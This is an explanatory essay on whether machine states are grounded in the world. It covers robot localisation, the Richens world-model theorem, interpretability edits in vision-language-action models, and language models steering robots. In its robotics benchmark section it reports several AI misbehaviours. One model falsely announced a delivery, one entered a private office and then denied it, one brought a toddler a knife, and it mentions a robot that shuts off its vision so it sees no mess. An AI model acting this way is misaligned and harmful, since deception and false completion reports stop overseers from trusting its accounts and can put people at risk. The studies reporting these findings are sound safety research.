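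Recovery depends heavily on how confident the wrong estimate is. If the tester sets the kitchen's probability to 99.9%, it takes five sightings for the hall to become slightly more likely than the kitchen. If she sets it to 100%, the estimate never recovers, because the hall's probability is then zero and multiplying it by anything leaves it at zero.

Software that discards too many sensor readings can also prevent a robot from recovering from a wrong position estimate. In crowded places, people block the sensors, so it makes sense to filter out readings that look wrong. *Markov Localization for Mobile Robots in Dynamic Environments* (2011) compares several filters. One ignored every reading that did not confirm the current estimate. This works well when the estimate is right, but the robot recovered poorly from a wrong one because the filter removed all the evidence of the error. With another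 filter, the robot recovered as efficiently as it did when using every reading.

Even moderate reliance on the past can make a robot's position estimate less accurate. The weighted average of wheels and window is a simple case of a Kalman filter, a standard method for blending predictions with measurements. *Hybrid Neural Network-Based Indoor Localisation System for Mobile Robots Using CSI Data* (2025) describes a simulation that moved a robot abruptly while a neural network estimated its position from radio signals. Adding a Kalman filter helped when the initial error was above 70 mm, but it made already accurate estimates worse because the filter took a long time to settle on the new position.

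### The kidnapped robot problem

Roboticists have long used an abrupt move of this kind as a test. Thrun, Fox and colleagues (2000) distinguish three tasks in *Robust Monte Carlo Localization for Mobile Robots*. In position tracking, the robot starts from a known position and only has to correct small errors. In global localisation, it starts with no idea where it is. In the kidnapped robot problem, somebody moves a robot that has located itself well, without signalling the move to it. Thrun and colleagues consider this the hardest task because the software may start with a confident estimate of the wrong place. Flint's kidnap test uses the same kind of move, but measures knowledge by the loss of performance.

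Many robots estimate their position with a particle filter, which stores a large collection of possible positions and headings, called particles. The estimated probability is highest where the particles are densest. When the robot moves, the software moves every particle by the same amount, plus some random error. It then weights each particle by how well the sensor readings fit that position and heading. Then it draws a new collection from the old one. Particles with higher weights are more likely to be copied, so those in the wrong places gradually disappear.

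Kidnapping is a problem for the same reason. Once all the particles are in the kitchen, there may be none near the robot's new position in the hall, and then sensor readings can't shift the estimate there. This is much the same as setting the probability of the hall to zero. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends a common remedy, which is to add some random particles at every step so that a few always land near the true position. Thrun and colleagues objected that the particles then no longer represent the right probabilities. Their alternative generates some particles from the latest sensor reading and then checks them against the robot's earlier position and movements.

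Other systems add random particles only when something seems wrong. *Monte Carlo-Based Indoor UAV Localization in Dynamic Environments* (2026) describes a small drone whose software tracks how well its particles have fitted the readings, both recently and over a longer period. If the recent fit falls below the long-term fit, the software starts adding random particles. In a simulated two-room office, this filter recovered from a kidnapping in 2.9 seconds, compared with 16.9 seconds for an ordinary particle filter.

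Results on a physical robot are less encouraging for the standard method. In *Lifelong Localization in Dynamic Indoor Environments Combining Odometry with Sparse Distance Sampling*, Bilevich, Buber and Halperin (2026) compared a widely used particle filter with their own method on an iRobot Create 3, a wheeled robot from the Roomba's maker. They picked the robot up and put it down in ten places in each of three environments, with people nearby and some of the furniture moved. Their method uses only 16 distance readings at a time. At every step, it searches the whole map for positions that fit enough of those readings, then uses the wheel data to choose between them.

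| Environment | Particle filter: recovered | Average time | New method: recovered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, 20 m² | 7 of 10 | 59 s | 10 of 10 | under 1 s |
| Apartment, 70 m² | 2 of 10 | 57 s | 10 of 10 | 12.3 s |
| Office floor, 600 m² | 0 of 10 | – | 10 of 10 | 15.7 s |

The researchers were testing their own method, and they placed the robot only ten times in each environment. But the comparison favoured the particle filter in one respect, because they told it to start searching from scratch each time they put the robot down and gave their own method no such signal. Even the new method can't tell apart two positions with identical surroundings, so the robot drove slowly forward until the view differed.

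A robot that stands still has more trouble finding its position. In *Tackling the Kidnapped Robot Problem via Sparse Feasible Hypothesis Sampling*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) explain that the particles then don't spread out, and several places may fit the robot's single view about equally well. They write that in practice people often have to enter the position by hand. Their own method, which uses a single laser scan, raised the average success rate by about 27 percentage points over the best existing method they tried.

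Given these results, a tester should try large changes as well as small ones in step 4 before concluding that sensing corrects the estimate. If she shifts a particle filter's estimate by half a metre, the filter will probably recover, because some particles are still close to the robot. But if she moves all the particles to another room, it may never recover, even with a working camera and an accurate map.

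### A mark that nothing rechecks

When the second robot finishes the kitchen, it marks the kitchen as done and plans a route through the remaining rooms. A tester can show that these marks affect what the robot does by changing them. If she marks a dirty hall as done, the robot skips it, which would be correct if the hall were clean. If she removes the mark from the kitchen, the robot goes back and vacuums it again.

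If somebody spills flour in the kitchen after the robot has left, the mark is still "done", because in this design only the robot's own cleaning changes it. So if the mark is supposed to be about whether the floor is clean, it fails the first step of the test. A dirt sensor would respond to the flour only from directly above it, and the mark keeps the robot out of the kitchen, so the robot can't collect the evidence that would correct the error.

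The mark does not pass step 4, because the robot's route restores it whatever the state of the floor. A careless tester might miss this, because if she changes the mark to "not done" on a clean floor, the robot vacuums the kitchen and the mark soon returns to "done". But the same would happen if the brushes were broken and the robot left all the dirt behind.

A designer might reasonably answer that "done" was only meant to show that the robot had passed over the area, and flour doesn't make that false. But the mark isn't fully reliable about this either, because it depends on the robot's position estimate at the time of cleaning. If the robot cleans the hall while its estimate wrongly places it in the kitchen, the kitchen gets the mark. A few sightings of the window will correct the position estimate, but the kitchen will stay marked.

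The standards for grounding give different results in this case. The mark carries information about the floor, because a floor that a robot has just vacuumed is usually cleaner than one it hasn't. If the designer put the mark there to track clean floors, then on a theory of function it is about the floor, and after the spill it is false. The thermostat's reading can also be false, when a candle is burning beneath it, but it recovers once somebody takes the candle away, while the mark would stay false until the robot next cleaned the kitchen. By the intervention test, this robot's position estimate is grounded, provided that it recovers from large errors, but its mark is not grounded in the present state of the floor.

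So one machine can have both grounded and ungrounded states, and the question "Are this robot's states about the world?" has no single answer. The simpler robot could do better with the flour, since it has no map to keep it from wandering back into the kitchen. An engineer could make the marks expire after a day, which would limit how long an error lasts. But expiry would depend only on time, so a floor would still be marked "done" for hours after a spill, and the robot would go back to floors that were still clean.

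### Brooks's robots without central models

Someone who saw only the floors the two robots had cleaned might not guess that one of them has a map. How much can a tester conclude about what is inside a machine from its competence alone?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought that AI researchers had been too quick to assume inner models. In a common design at the time, one part of the system turned sensor data into a description of the world, another planned from that description, and a third carried out the plan. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) proposed dividing the system into activities instead. Each activity, such as avoiding obstacles or wandering, connects sensing directly to movement and runs in parallel with the others, with little communication between them. Brooks reported that a series of mobile robots built on these principles had worked without supervision in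 ordinary offices.

This view appeals largely because of the idea that the world is its own best model. A map of the furniture can be out of date, but a robot that turns when it bumps into a chair is responding to where the chair is now, so it doesn't need to have recorded the chair's position. The robot with no map can't make the second robot's mistake about the flour because it has no mark that could be wrong. However, it also can't go straight to the kitchen when somebody asks.

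Brooks accepted some kinds of representation, despite the title of his paper. In a later passage quoted in *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*, he said it was invalid to criticise him for rejecting them all. He had rejected traditional representation schemes and explicit representations of goals, but accepted "representations which are partial models of the world". His robots are therefore good evidence that useful behaviour doesn't need a complete central model. They don't show that it can occur without any internal state that tracks the world, since even a bump signal is such a state.

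*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) argues that the good regulator theorem, which Conant and Ashby published in 1970, shows only that, under strong assumptions, the best controller responds to each state in a fixed way. The theorem is often summarised as saying that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it, which can seem to contradict what Brooks argued. But a controller that did the same thing in every state would also respond to each state in a fixed way, and it would be odd to call that controller a model.

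### The theorem of Richens and colleagues

Richens and colleagues prove that a system must contain a model of its environment if it is good enough at a wide enough range of goals. They define a model as an approximation of the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chances that action a in state s leads to state s′. For a cleaning robot, one such probability might be the chance that driving forward at a carpet edge gets it onto the carpet.

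The theorem assumes that:

- the environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in;
- the probabilities don't change over time, and every state is reachable from every other;
- the agent has at least two actions and always chooses the same one given the same history and goal.

A goal is a sequence of things to achieve in order, or a choice between several such sequences. In one of the paper's examples, a robot must clean the kitchen and the living room in either order and then return to its charger. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence, so this goal has a depth of three. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is its maximum failure rate relative to an optimal agent.

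Somebody who can give such an agent different goals and watch its choices can then calculate an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

If the robot gets over the carpet edge 80% of the time and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.08 with n = 51 and about 0.04 with n = 201. Agents that can handle longer goals must therefore contain more accurate models. For a rare event with a probability of 1%, however, the bound at n = 51 is about 0.02, twice the event's probability, so the agent need not have learned anything useful about it.

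In the proof, the agent chooses between two bets. Suppose the robot will try the carpet edge ten times. With its first action, it must commit to aiming for either at most r successes or more than r. The researcher offers this choice with different values of r. When r is 7, an optimal robot chooses "more than 7", which has a 68% chance. When r is 8, it switches to "at most 8", which has a 62% chance. The switch at 8 out of 10 shows that the probability of success is about 0.8. A less reliable agent may switch a little early or late, so the error also depends on δ.

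The theorem doesn't cover an agent with only immediate goals. Richens and colleagues prove that even if an agent is optimal for every goal it must achieve with its next action, nobody can work out the transition probabilities from its choices. The agent only has to pick the action most likely to succeed, however likely that is. For a robot stuck against a table leg, turning is better than pushing, whether turning frees it 60% or 90% of the time. Our first robot is even further from the theorem's conditions, because it has one fixed way of behaving and can't take instructions.

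A long goal doesn't by itself require a model either. Under the theorem's assumptions, a robot that moves at random will, with probability 1, eventually clean the kitchen, then the living room, and then reach its charger. The goal has no time limit, so this robot satisfies it as well as any robot could, despite having no model. The theorem relies on success across many goals, including some that force the agent to compare probabilities.

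In experiments with a small artificial environment of 20 states and 5 actions, the researchers recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals. The accuracy depended on a low average failure rate on long goals. This makes the result more relevant to real machines, because none of them does well at everything, though a house is far more complicated than the environment tested.

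### What the theorem leaves open

Richens and colleagues say they have proved that a model exists in the agent's policy (its overall way of choosing actions), but not that the agent uses the model to plan. The theorem also doesn't identify any internal state that a tester could overwrite. A tester could learn from the theorem that a sufficiently capable robot contains information about carpet edges, but not where that information is stored or whether a particular mark on the robot's map is about the floor.

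Researchers often conclude that a network has a world model when editing its activations changes its behaviour as if the world had changed. Richens and colleagues also warn that this risks circular reasoning, because expecting sensible behaviour after an intervention already assumes that the system has a causal model. The risk is real for anyone who takes sensible behaviour for granted. But a tester who changes the robot's position estimate and measures where it drives hasn't assumed the result, because the robot could have ignored the change.

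The original theorem required an agent that sees the complete state of its environment, and no household robot can see into every room at once. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes this requirement and allows agents to act at random, provided δ is below one half. Without that limit, an agent could toss a coin between the two bets and reveal nothing. The paper also shows that far fewer goals are enough.

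Cifuentes points out that the extended theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals are about the real states of the environment, so the agent can achieve one without being able to detect it. An optimal agent still has to choose the better bet at the start, and that choice depends on the true probabilities. If the goals are about observations instead, the proof no longer works, and an agent that can't observe anything useful can be optimal without any knowledge of the world. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if slow success counted for less than fast success, as it would for a robot with a limited battery.

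The condition about goals matters for cleaning robots because their designers often define success by what the robot's sensors report. A robot can be very good at seeing no mess, as the one that shuts off its own vision is, even if its choices don't depend on how much flour is on the floor.

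## Robots run by vision-language-action models

A cleaning robot's position estimate is easy to overwrite because an engineer defined and named that variable. Many newer robots run on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. Its internal states form during training and have no labels, so a tester has to find a state before changing it.

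### Roy's robot and the red cup

An older robot has the kind of record that a tester would like to find in a vision-language-action model. In *A Mechanistic Model of Three Facets of Meaning*, Roy (2007) describes Ripley, a jointed arm on a table with a gripper and two small cameras at its end. Ripley's program keeps a record of the objects on the table. When a person says that there is a red cup on the robot's left, the program adds a cup to the record, even though the cameras are pointing elsewhere. Asked where the cup is, Ripley answers "On the left", but it answers that it has no idea how big the cup is. Once the arm has turned to look, the program fills in the exact position and the size. The same record guides the arm when the person asks for the cup. In Roy's example the cup is slippery, and after three failed attempts the program records the failure and Ripley says sorry.

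The spoken sentence serves as step 2 of the thermostat test, since it sets an internal state without changing anything on the table. Ripley's record also does well on other steps, because the program updates an object's position as the cameras follow it and deletes the object when looking and touching give no evidence for it. If someone falsely reports a cup, the cup should therefore stay in the record only until Ripley looks for it.

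In *Semiotic Schemas*, Roy (2005) had already made two-way contact with the world a condition of grounding. A robot has a grounded belief about a cup if that cup caused the belief and the belief supports predictions about how the robot's actions would affect the cup. A belief that comes only from what someone said is not directly grounded, because it depends on another agent's contact with the cup.

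Ripley could handle only the few kinds of objects and actions its designers built in. A vision-language-action model can handle many more, but it has no list of objects for a tester to inspect.

### From images and an instruction to movement

Such a model usually begins as a network that has learned from images and text. Researchers then train it to imitate recordings of robots doing tasks, often with a person at the controls. When it runs, it repeats three operations:

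1. It cuts each camera image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, called a token. The words of the instruction also become tokens and, in most models, so do measurements of the robot's own joints.
2. The tokens pass through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the tokens using information from other tokens, so what the model computes about the image can depend on the instruction. The numbers at each layer are the model's activations, and these are the internal states that a tester can read and change.
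3. The model outputs one movement or a short series of movements, called a chunk. The robot carries out some or all of it, takes new images and starts again.

*Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two designs for the last step, producing the robot's movements. OpenVLA generates movements one token at a time, as a language model generates words. In π0.5, a smaller network called the action expert uses the main network's activations to refine random numbers into a smooth movement over several rounds.

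### Probes, sparse features and edits

To find a state, a tester can train a probe, a small model that reads a fact about the world off another model's activations. The simplest kind is linear. If x is the list of activations at some layer, the probe's estimate is

ŷ = w·x + b

where the weights w and the constant b are whatever best fits a set of recordings. Buurmeijer and colleagues trained probes like this on four models. For the position of the gripper, the probes explained between 81% and 100% of the variation in recordings that they had not trained on. They did less well at predicting the movement the robot was about to make.

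If a model receives joint measurements as input, encoding the robot's position is a modest achievement, because the position follows from the measurements. OpenVLA's only sensory input is one image, so any information about the position that a probe finds in its activations must have come from that image. In both cases, the probe establishes a correlation, and the model may not use the information.

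An edit is what tests for use. Suppose a probe estimates how high the robot will lift an object. The smallest change to x that moves the estimate from ŷ to a target t is

u = (t − ŷ) w / |w|²

In a toy example with two activations, let x = (0.10, 0.05), w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = 0. The probe's estimate is 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.10 m. To raise it to 0.20 m, the tester adds 0.10 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.06, 0.08) to x. Real models have a thousand or more activations per token, but the calculation is the same. The formula guarantees that the probe's estimate will change, but an experiment is needed to find out whether the robot lifts the object any higher.

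Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder doesn't require the tester to decide in advance what to look for. It learns a large collection of directions, called features, such that adding together a few of them approximately rebuilds any list of activations. Researchers then look at what each feature responds to. An ordinary feature has a single number, its strength, which is poorly suited to representing something like a position on a table. A block-sparse featurizer gives each feature several numbers, so one feature can represent both the presence of something and how it varies.

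### Changing speed and height

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, interpreted units inside these networks without using a probe. Each layer contains thousands of units, and each unit adds a fixed list of numbers, scaled according to the input, to a token's representation. The researchers translated each list into the words it would make more likely if the model were writing text. One unit in the network from which π0 was developed made "mouse" and "keyboard" more likely. They then selected groups of units whose words related to being fast, slow, high or low, and set those units to a chosen strength while the model ran.

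They tested this in simulation on OpenVLA, using ten household tasks with ten trials per task for each setting. The gripper's displacement was on average 28% larger with the "fast" units than with the "slow" ones. On a real arm, a version of π0 carried a toy penguin to a basket ten times for each kind of edit. The "low" edit produced the lowest paths, but the "high" edit produced paths much like those with no edit. Likewise, in a similar task with a toy seal, the "slow" edit affected speed but the "fast" edit had little effect. The edits had more effect than adding the corresponding word to the instruction, and forcing random units made little difference.

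The speed results from the real arm need careful interpretation. At each moment, the researchers computed what the model would command under every edit, but the arm carried out only the unedited movement. The slower commands they measured were therefore never executed, and the model produced them while the arm was moving at its unedited speed.

It is also hard to say what in the room the "slow" units are about. They resemble the thermostat's dial more than its strip, because the world is supposed to change to match them. Even the label is uncertain, since Häon and colleagues warn that a group of units may mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck".

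### Changing the grip and the choice of object

Buurmeijer and colleagues first checked that larger edits had larger effects. They added multiples of the probe's weights to the activations of two models that generate movements in different ways. Across 50 simulated episodes, larger multiples generally produced larger changes in the commanded vertical movement. The effect on the command to open or close the gripper was less regular.

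They then ran π0.5 in a closed loop, so each edited movement changed what the cameras recorded next. They tested the wine bottle task in simulation, with 100 trials per method, and the other tasks on a real arm, with 50.

| Preferred behaviour | No edit | Changed instruction | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take a wine bottle by its base | 28% | 40% | 73% |
| Take a mug of coffee by its handle | 14% | 46% | 74% |
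| Choose a banana, not a metal fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 100% |
| Choose a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 100% |

The mug experiment shows why a tester has to check the robot's behavior as well as the probe's estimate. The edit always brought the estimate into the chosen range, but in 26% of trials the robot still gripped the mug by its rim, with a finger in the coffee. The probe must have missed part of what determines the grip.

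In the blender task, the edited activations clearly control which object the arm picks up, but it is less clear what they represent. If the banana was always on the left, an edit that represented "reach left" would have the same effect as one that represented "banana". A tester has to change the banana's position to tell which one the edit represents.

### Told to fetch a banana, sent to an apple

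*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) reports a set of experiments that did move it. The researchers put two objects, such as a banana and an apple, at opposite ends of a table, so that the first chunk of movement would reveal which one the model was aiming for. They told the model, MolmoAct2, to pick up the banana, and tried to redirect it to the apple without changing the images or the instruction. They found three places in the network where this was possible:

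- *What the target is.* At an early layer, they edited the token for the noun in the instruction.
- *Where each object appears.* At a middle layer, they edited the 63 image tokens that cover the table.
- *Where the arm should go.* At a late layer, they edited the token from which the model reads out its action.

As a yardstick, they copied over all the relevant activations from a run that aimed at the other object, a method called activation patching. They then looked for the smallest set of features that would do most of the same work, and tested that set on 52 comparisons that had played no part in the search. If Δp is the shift that full patching causes in the end point of the planned movement, and Δs is the shift from the selected features alone, the score is

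R = 100 × (Δs · Δp) / |Δp|²

For example, if patching moves the end point 30 cm to the right and the features move it 27 cm to the right, R is 90%. Any shift at right angles to that direction does not change the score.

| What the edit changes | Three-dimensional features: number used | Score | Ordinary features: number used | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the target is | 2.2 | 83.8% | 3.5 | 81.9% |
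| Where each object appears | 20.4 | 84.6% | 36.3 | 97.3% |
| Where the arm should go | 1.0 | 99.7% | 1.0 | 98.2% |

A single three-dimensional feature reproduced 99.7% of the full effect at the last stage. That figure measures the size of a shift, not how often the robot fetched the apple. An ordinary feature did nearly as well there, and ordinary features were better at changing where objects appear. The three-dimensional edits are also less compact than their feature count suggests, since 20.4 features of three numbers each come to about 61 numbers, compared with 36 for the ordinary edits.

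The middle stage comes closest to a real test of grounding. To get those edits, the researchers swapped the two objects on the table and recorded the activations in both layouts. They had changed the world and found a state that changed with it. When they put the swapped activations into a run where nothing had moved, the model planned a reach to the end of the table where the banana would have been. This covers the first three steps, but only for two positions and for a planned movement that no arm carried out.

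The edit to where the arm should go was one fixed list of numbers, and it worked on pairs of objects that weren't used to choose it, so it can't be specifically about apples. It might stand for a place, such as the right-hand end of the table, or for a movement, such as reaching to the right. A tester could check by starting the arm at the far right. If the edit stands for a place, the planned movement should become short or turn back to the left. If it stands for a movement, the arm should overshoot.

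The researchers tested only the noun edits in complete episodes, in which the robot had to put an object in a basket. They ran 60 trials with three pairs of objects, moving the objects and the basket each time. In all 60 trials, the robot went for the object that the edit redirected it to, and in 56 it got that object into the basket. With ordinary features, it chose that object in 53 trials and got it into the basket in 45.

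The edit was the same in every trial for a given pair and direction, so it contained no information about where the apple was in a particular trial. The arm still found the apple, so some later part of the network must have located it from the images. This is much better evidence than a test in which the banana might always be on the left. But the edited state was about which object the robot should fetch, and that doesn't change when the apple moves. The states that should change are the ones for where objects appear and where the arm should go, and those were tested only in open loop. The researchers note that using them in closed loop would require tracking image regions as they move.

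### Edits that rescue a failing robot

Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboIRS*, tried to make a robot succeed more often in unfamiliar conditions by editing its model's activations. For each task, they recorded up to ten successes and ten failures, and trained linear probes on activations in π0.5's action expert to distinguish the two. They then added a multiple of a probe's weights to the activations as the robot worked.

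Over 15 simulated tasks with changed backgrounds or rearranged objects, the average success rate rose from 44.4% to 66.2%. With edits in a random direction, it was 44.0%. The method also helped a real robot that had learned its tasks against a plain background and was tested in a different scene. The robot removed a memory module from a computer's main board in 22 of 50 attempts, up from 12, and pulled out a USB connector in 16 of 50, up from 6.

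In one simulated task, a robot had to get a tin of alphabet soup after the experimenters had swapped the positions of the objects. Without the edit, the robot often took the butter instead, and it succeeded in 39% of trials. This looks like a failure of step 1, because the state guiding the arm seems to have tracked the place where the soup used to be. With the edit, the robot succeeded in 90%, so the edit may have restored a connection to the soup.

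The edit that helped with the soup task seems to have corrected a particular mistake rather than restored a connection to soup. Lei and colleagues tried pushing activations in one direction, and tried the other if performance got steadily worse. In six of the 15 simulated tasks, and in both real ones, they ended up pushing towards the side that the probe had learned to associate with failure. The soup task was one of these. They also applied the soup edit to the same task in a changed room, where the robot tended to confuse the soup with salad dressing. There, the robot succeeded 46% of the time with the edit and 59% without it. An edit that restored a connection to soup should have helped in both rooms.

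### What the four studies leave untested

In step 3, the tester checks whether the new action fits the content the state is supposed to have. She can't do this if she chose the direction of the edit by trying both directions, because she made no prediction that could fail. The table compares the studies against all five steps.

| Study | State follows the world | Edit changes the action | New action suits the edited state | State recovers after release | Robot does worse when the state lags |
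|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Häon and colleagues | No clear referent | Yes, but only planned for speed on the real arm | For "low" and "slow" | Not tested | Not tested |
| Buurmeijer and colleagues | Correlation with the gripper's position | Yes | Mostly | Not tested | Not tested |
| *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers* | Yes, for two layouts | Yes | Yes, with complete episodes for the noun only | Not tested | Not tested |
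| Lei and colleagues | Not tested | Yes | Unclear | Not tested | Not tested |

Recovery is partly predictable. π0.5 has no memory from one chunk to the next, so once the tester stops editing, the activations depend only on the new images, the joint measurements and the instruction. They should return to normal as quickly as a thermostat's reading does. But by then the arm may be hovering over the apple, and in the recordings the model learned to imitate, an open gripper just above an apple is usually about to pick it up. The robot might therefore go on to take the apple, even though the editing has stopped and the instruction still contains the word "banana".

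The nearest existing evidence comes from an experiment with the gripper in *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers*. The researchers had found a feature in π0.5 that became active after missed grasps. It responded at 56 of 81 moments when the robot was recovering from a miss, and at none of 25 moments in successful grasps. They used it to find similar moments in the training recordings, then trained a new copy of the model that could not learn from those moments, which made up 1.4% of the data. To test both models, they closed the gripper by hand just before it reached the object. The ordinary model reopened it after 3.1 seconds on average, and the new copy after 12.9 seconds, in 15 trials each. (For five trials, the paper gives 1.9 and 14.3 seconds.)

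So at least one model of this kind can detect and correct a disturbance to its own body. This is evidence against the claim in *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence*, a 2026 survey by the AEI Team, that the prevailing approach leads to "a complete absence of in-situ error recovery". The claim is more plausible for long tasks, where a robot has to notice that something went wrong several minutes ago.

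A fuller test would need only existing methods and could use the state for where the arm should go, which is convenient because it sits in a single token. The tester could first slide the apple across the table in small steps and check whether the state changes in proportion. She could then edit the state to redirect the arm from the banana to the apple, stop the edit when the arm is a quarter, half or three quarters of the way there, and record both the activations and the path. Finally, she could move the banana during a normal reach while holding the state at its old value for a second. If the robot misses more often than when she moves the banana without holding the state, it was relying on that state to find the banana. Random edits of the same size would show how much of the harm comes from interfering with the activations at all.

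### Language models in charge of a household robot

Some companies use a language model to decide what a robot should do and a vision-language-action model to move its limbs. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested only the deciding, on a wheeled robot simple enough not to need a vision-language-action model. The language model received photographs and a map drawn by the robot's own software. It could drive and turn the robot, send it to a point on the map, and exchange messages with people. The researchers, at Andon Labs, divided the job of delivering butter in a home or office into five smaller tasks and one complete run. Six models attempted each task five times, and three people did the same tasks by remote control with the same tools.

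| Task | Six models, average | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the packages by the exit | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| Work out which bag holds the butter | 43% | 80% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has moved, and ask where they are | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the recipient confirms taking the butter | 10% | 20% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in short stages | 20% | 60% | 100% |
| Deliver the butter from start to finish | 27% | 40% | 100% |

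Overall, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 40% and people scored 95%. A version of Gemini with extra training for robots scored 27%.

The task with the missing recipient is a version of the kidnap test in which the person moves and the robot keeps using its old map. In 30 attempts, no model noticed that the recipient was missing and asked about it, although the robot took photographs whenever it moved. The models may have misread the photographs, but we would also expect this result if they followed a mark on the map that, like the cleaning robot's "done", nothing they saw could override.

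One result of the waiting task closely resembled McCarthy's stuck valve. Grok 4 announced that it had delivered the butter, then left for its charger six seconds later. The message depended on the robot's arrival, not on whether anybody had taken the butter.

Claude Opus 4.1 scored 60% on planning a route, but the researchers attributed this to luck. The models kept choosing points in a straight line through walls, and after repeated failures the robot could drift round a corner until it was close enough to finish.

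Those models are now more than a year old, and newer ones are much better at some of these tasks. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, models draw floor plans of 50 apartments from about 20 photographs each. Gemini 4 Carbon matches the human score with 0.586, on a scale where random plans score 0 and perfect ones 1. In *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 operated a robot dog without human help and was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team at the tasks that people had completed the year before. An earlier Claude had failed even to connect to the robot on its own.

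General-purpose models can also control an arm directly. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes GPT-6 Astra using a cheap arm to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture, with very good results after five attempts. On a two-armed robot, Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, found that Astra succeeded in 90% of trials on a test of choosing the right object, against 30% for conventional control software. Astra worked from camera images and controlled the movements itself. When it instead used text descriptions to choose from ready-made movements, it managed only 25% on an easier test. This comparison comes from a company blog, and the two set-ups differ in more than one way, but the result fits the idea that the model does better inside a loop of perception and action.

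A model could still score well in one room by memorising it. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) guards against this in a simulated benchmark of ten tasks. Each model practises a task five times and keeps only the notes and code it wrote. It then faces ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details, where a note about how to search a shelf would still help but one about which shelf held the cup would not. To get Flint's measure from this benchmark, testers would also have to run each model in the new scenes with notes from those scenes, and compare the results.

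A model can be skilled at a task without understanding the scene around it. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five recent Claude models in six everyday scenarios designed to bring out failures. The models nearly always behaved well when the scenarios were written descriptions, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. A written description already contains the words "toddler" and "knife", whereas a model controlling a robot has to recognize the toddler and the knife in the scene.

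Another of their results has a different cause. In 62 of 100 runs, Claude Fable 5.1 took the robot into a private office and then denied having gone in, although it knew or suspected that it had. Better cameras would not fix this, because the model had information about where the robot had been and its report didn't match.

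## A language model that only answers in text

Unlike the robots discussed so far, a language model that only answers in text has no sensors. Somebody types a question and the model writes an answer. The loop between sensing and acting is open, because the model gets no information about what its answer led to unless the person types again.

Suppose somebody asks such a model when a certain shop opens. It answers "nine", the time given by the shop's website, a few reviews and a local guide in its training text. If the shop later switches to ten, the model stays the same. It keeps answering "nine", and people who rely on it arrive an hour early, until somebody tells the model about the change or its developers retrain it. A thermostat's reading would change within minutes if the room's temperature changed.

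The model's answer used to be right, and not by accident. If the shop had always opened at eight, the website would have listed eight, and the model would have answered eight. This is a reason to doubt that the model only ever had a state about what people write.

### Text as an indirect channel

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller make the sceptical case with a thought experiment. Two castaways on neighbouring islands send each other messages by telegraph, and a very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers each castaway itself. The octopus has never come across a coconut, so its messages about coconuts seem to mean nothing until a castaway reads them.

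Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that the signals were always connected to the world. People write about the things they deal with, and those dealings leave traces in the text. Even word order can follow the order of events, as in "Veni, vidi, vici". Humans rely on such traces too. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still refer to it because a chain of testimony connects them with people who have handled it. On this view, the chain extends to language models too.

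Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, traces how the world affects a language model. The world shapes what people do, which shapes what they write, and training on that writing changes the model's parameters, the stored numbers that determine its activations and answers. At each training step, the model assigns a probability p to every word that might come next. Training raises the score of the word that did come next in proportion to 1 − p, and lowers the score of every other word in proportion to its own p. Suppose that after "the shop opens at" the model gives "nine" 60%, "ten" 30% and "eight" 10%, and the text continues with "ten". The changes in score are then proportional to +0.7 for "ten", −0.6 for "nine" and −0.1 for "eight". The shop affects the model only through changes like these, which end when training stops.

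So the channel carries information, but the information becomes outdated. Suppose half the shops in a town open at nine and half at ten, and the model is right about 90% of them when its training text ends. Its answers then carry 0.53 bits of mutual information per shop, as much as the thermostat's contact carried about the room. If one shop in ten switches each year, the model is right about 82% of them after a year (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and the mutual information falls to 0.32 bits. After five years, it is right about 63% of them, and the mutual information is 0.05 bits.

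Many texts help a language model in the same way that several strips helped the thermostat. If one review gives the wrong hours and four other pages give the right ones, a model that has learned which kinds of page to trust can be more accurate than a typical page. But when the hours change, every older page becomes outdated at once, just as putting a lamp beside every strip would make them all wrong together.

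### Five kinds of grounding

Coelho Mollo and Millière first circulated their paper in 2023, and Coelho Mollo and Millière published the final version in February 2026. They think that much of the disagreement about language models comes from using one word for five different connections:

- *Referential grounding* connects a representation with a thing in the world, as "Paris" is connected with the city.
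- *Sensorimotor grounding* connects a word with a system's own sensory or motor representations, such as "football" with the look of a pitch and the movement of a kick.
- *Relational grounding* connects words with other words, such as "bachelor" with "unmarried".
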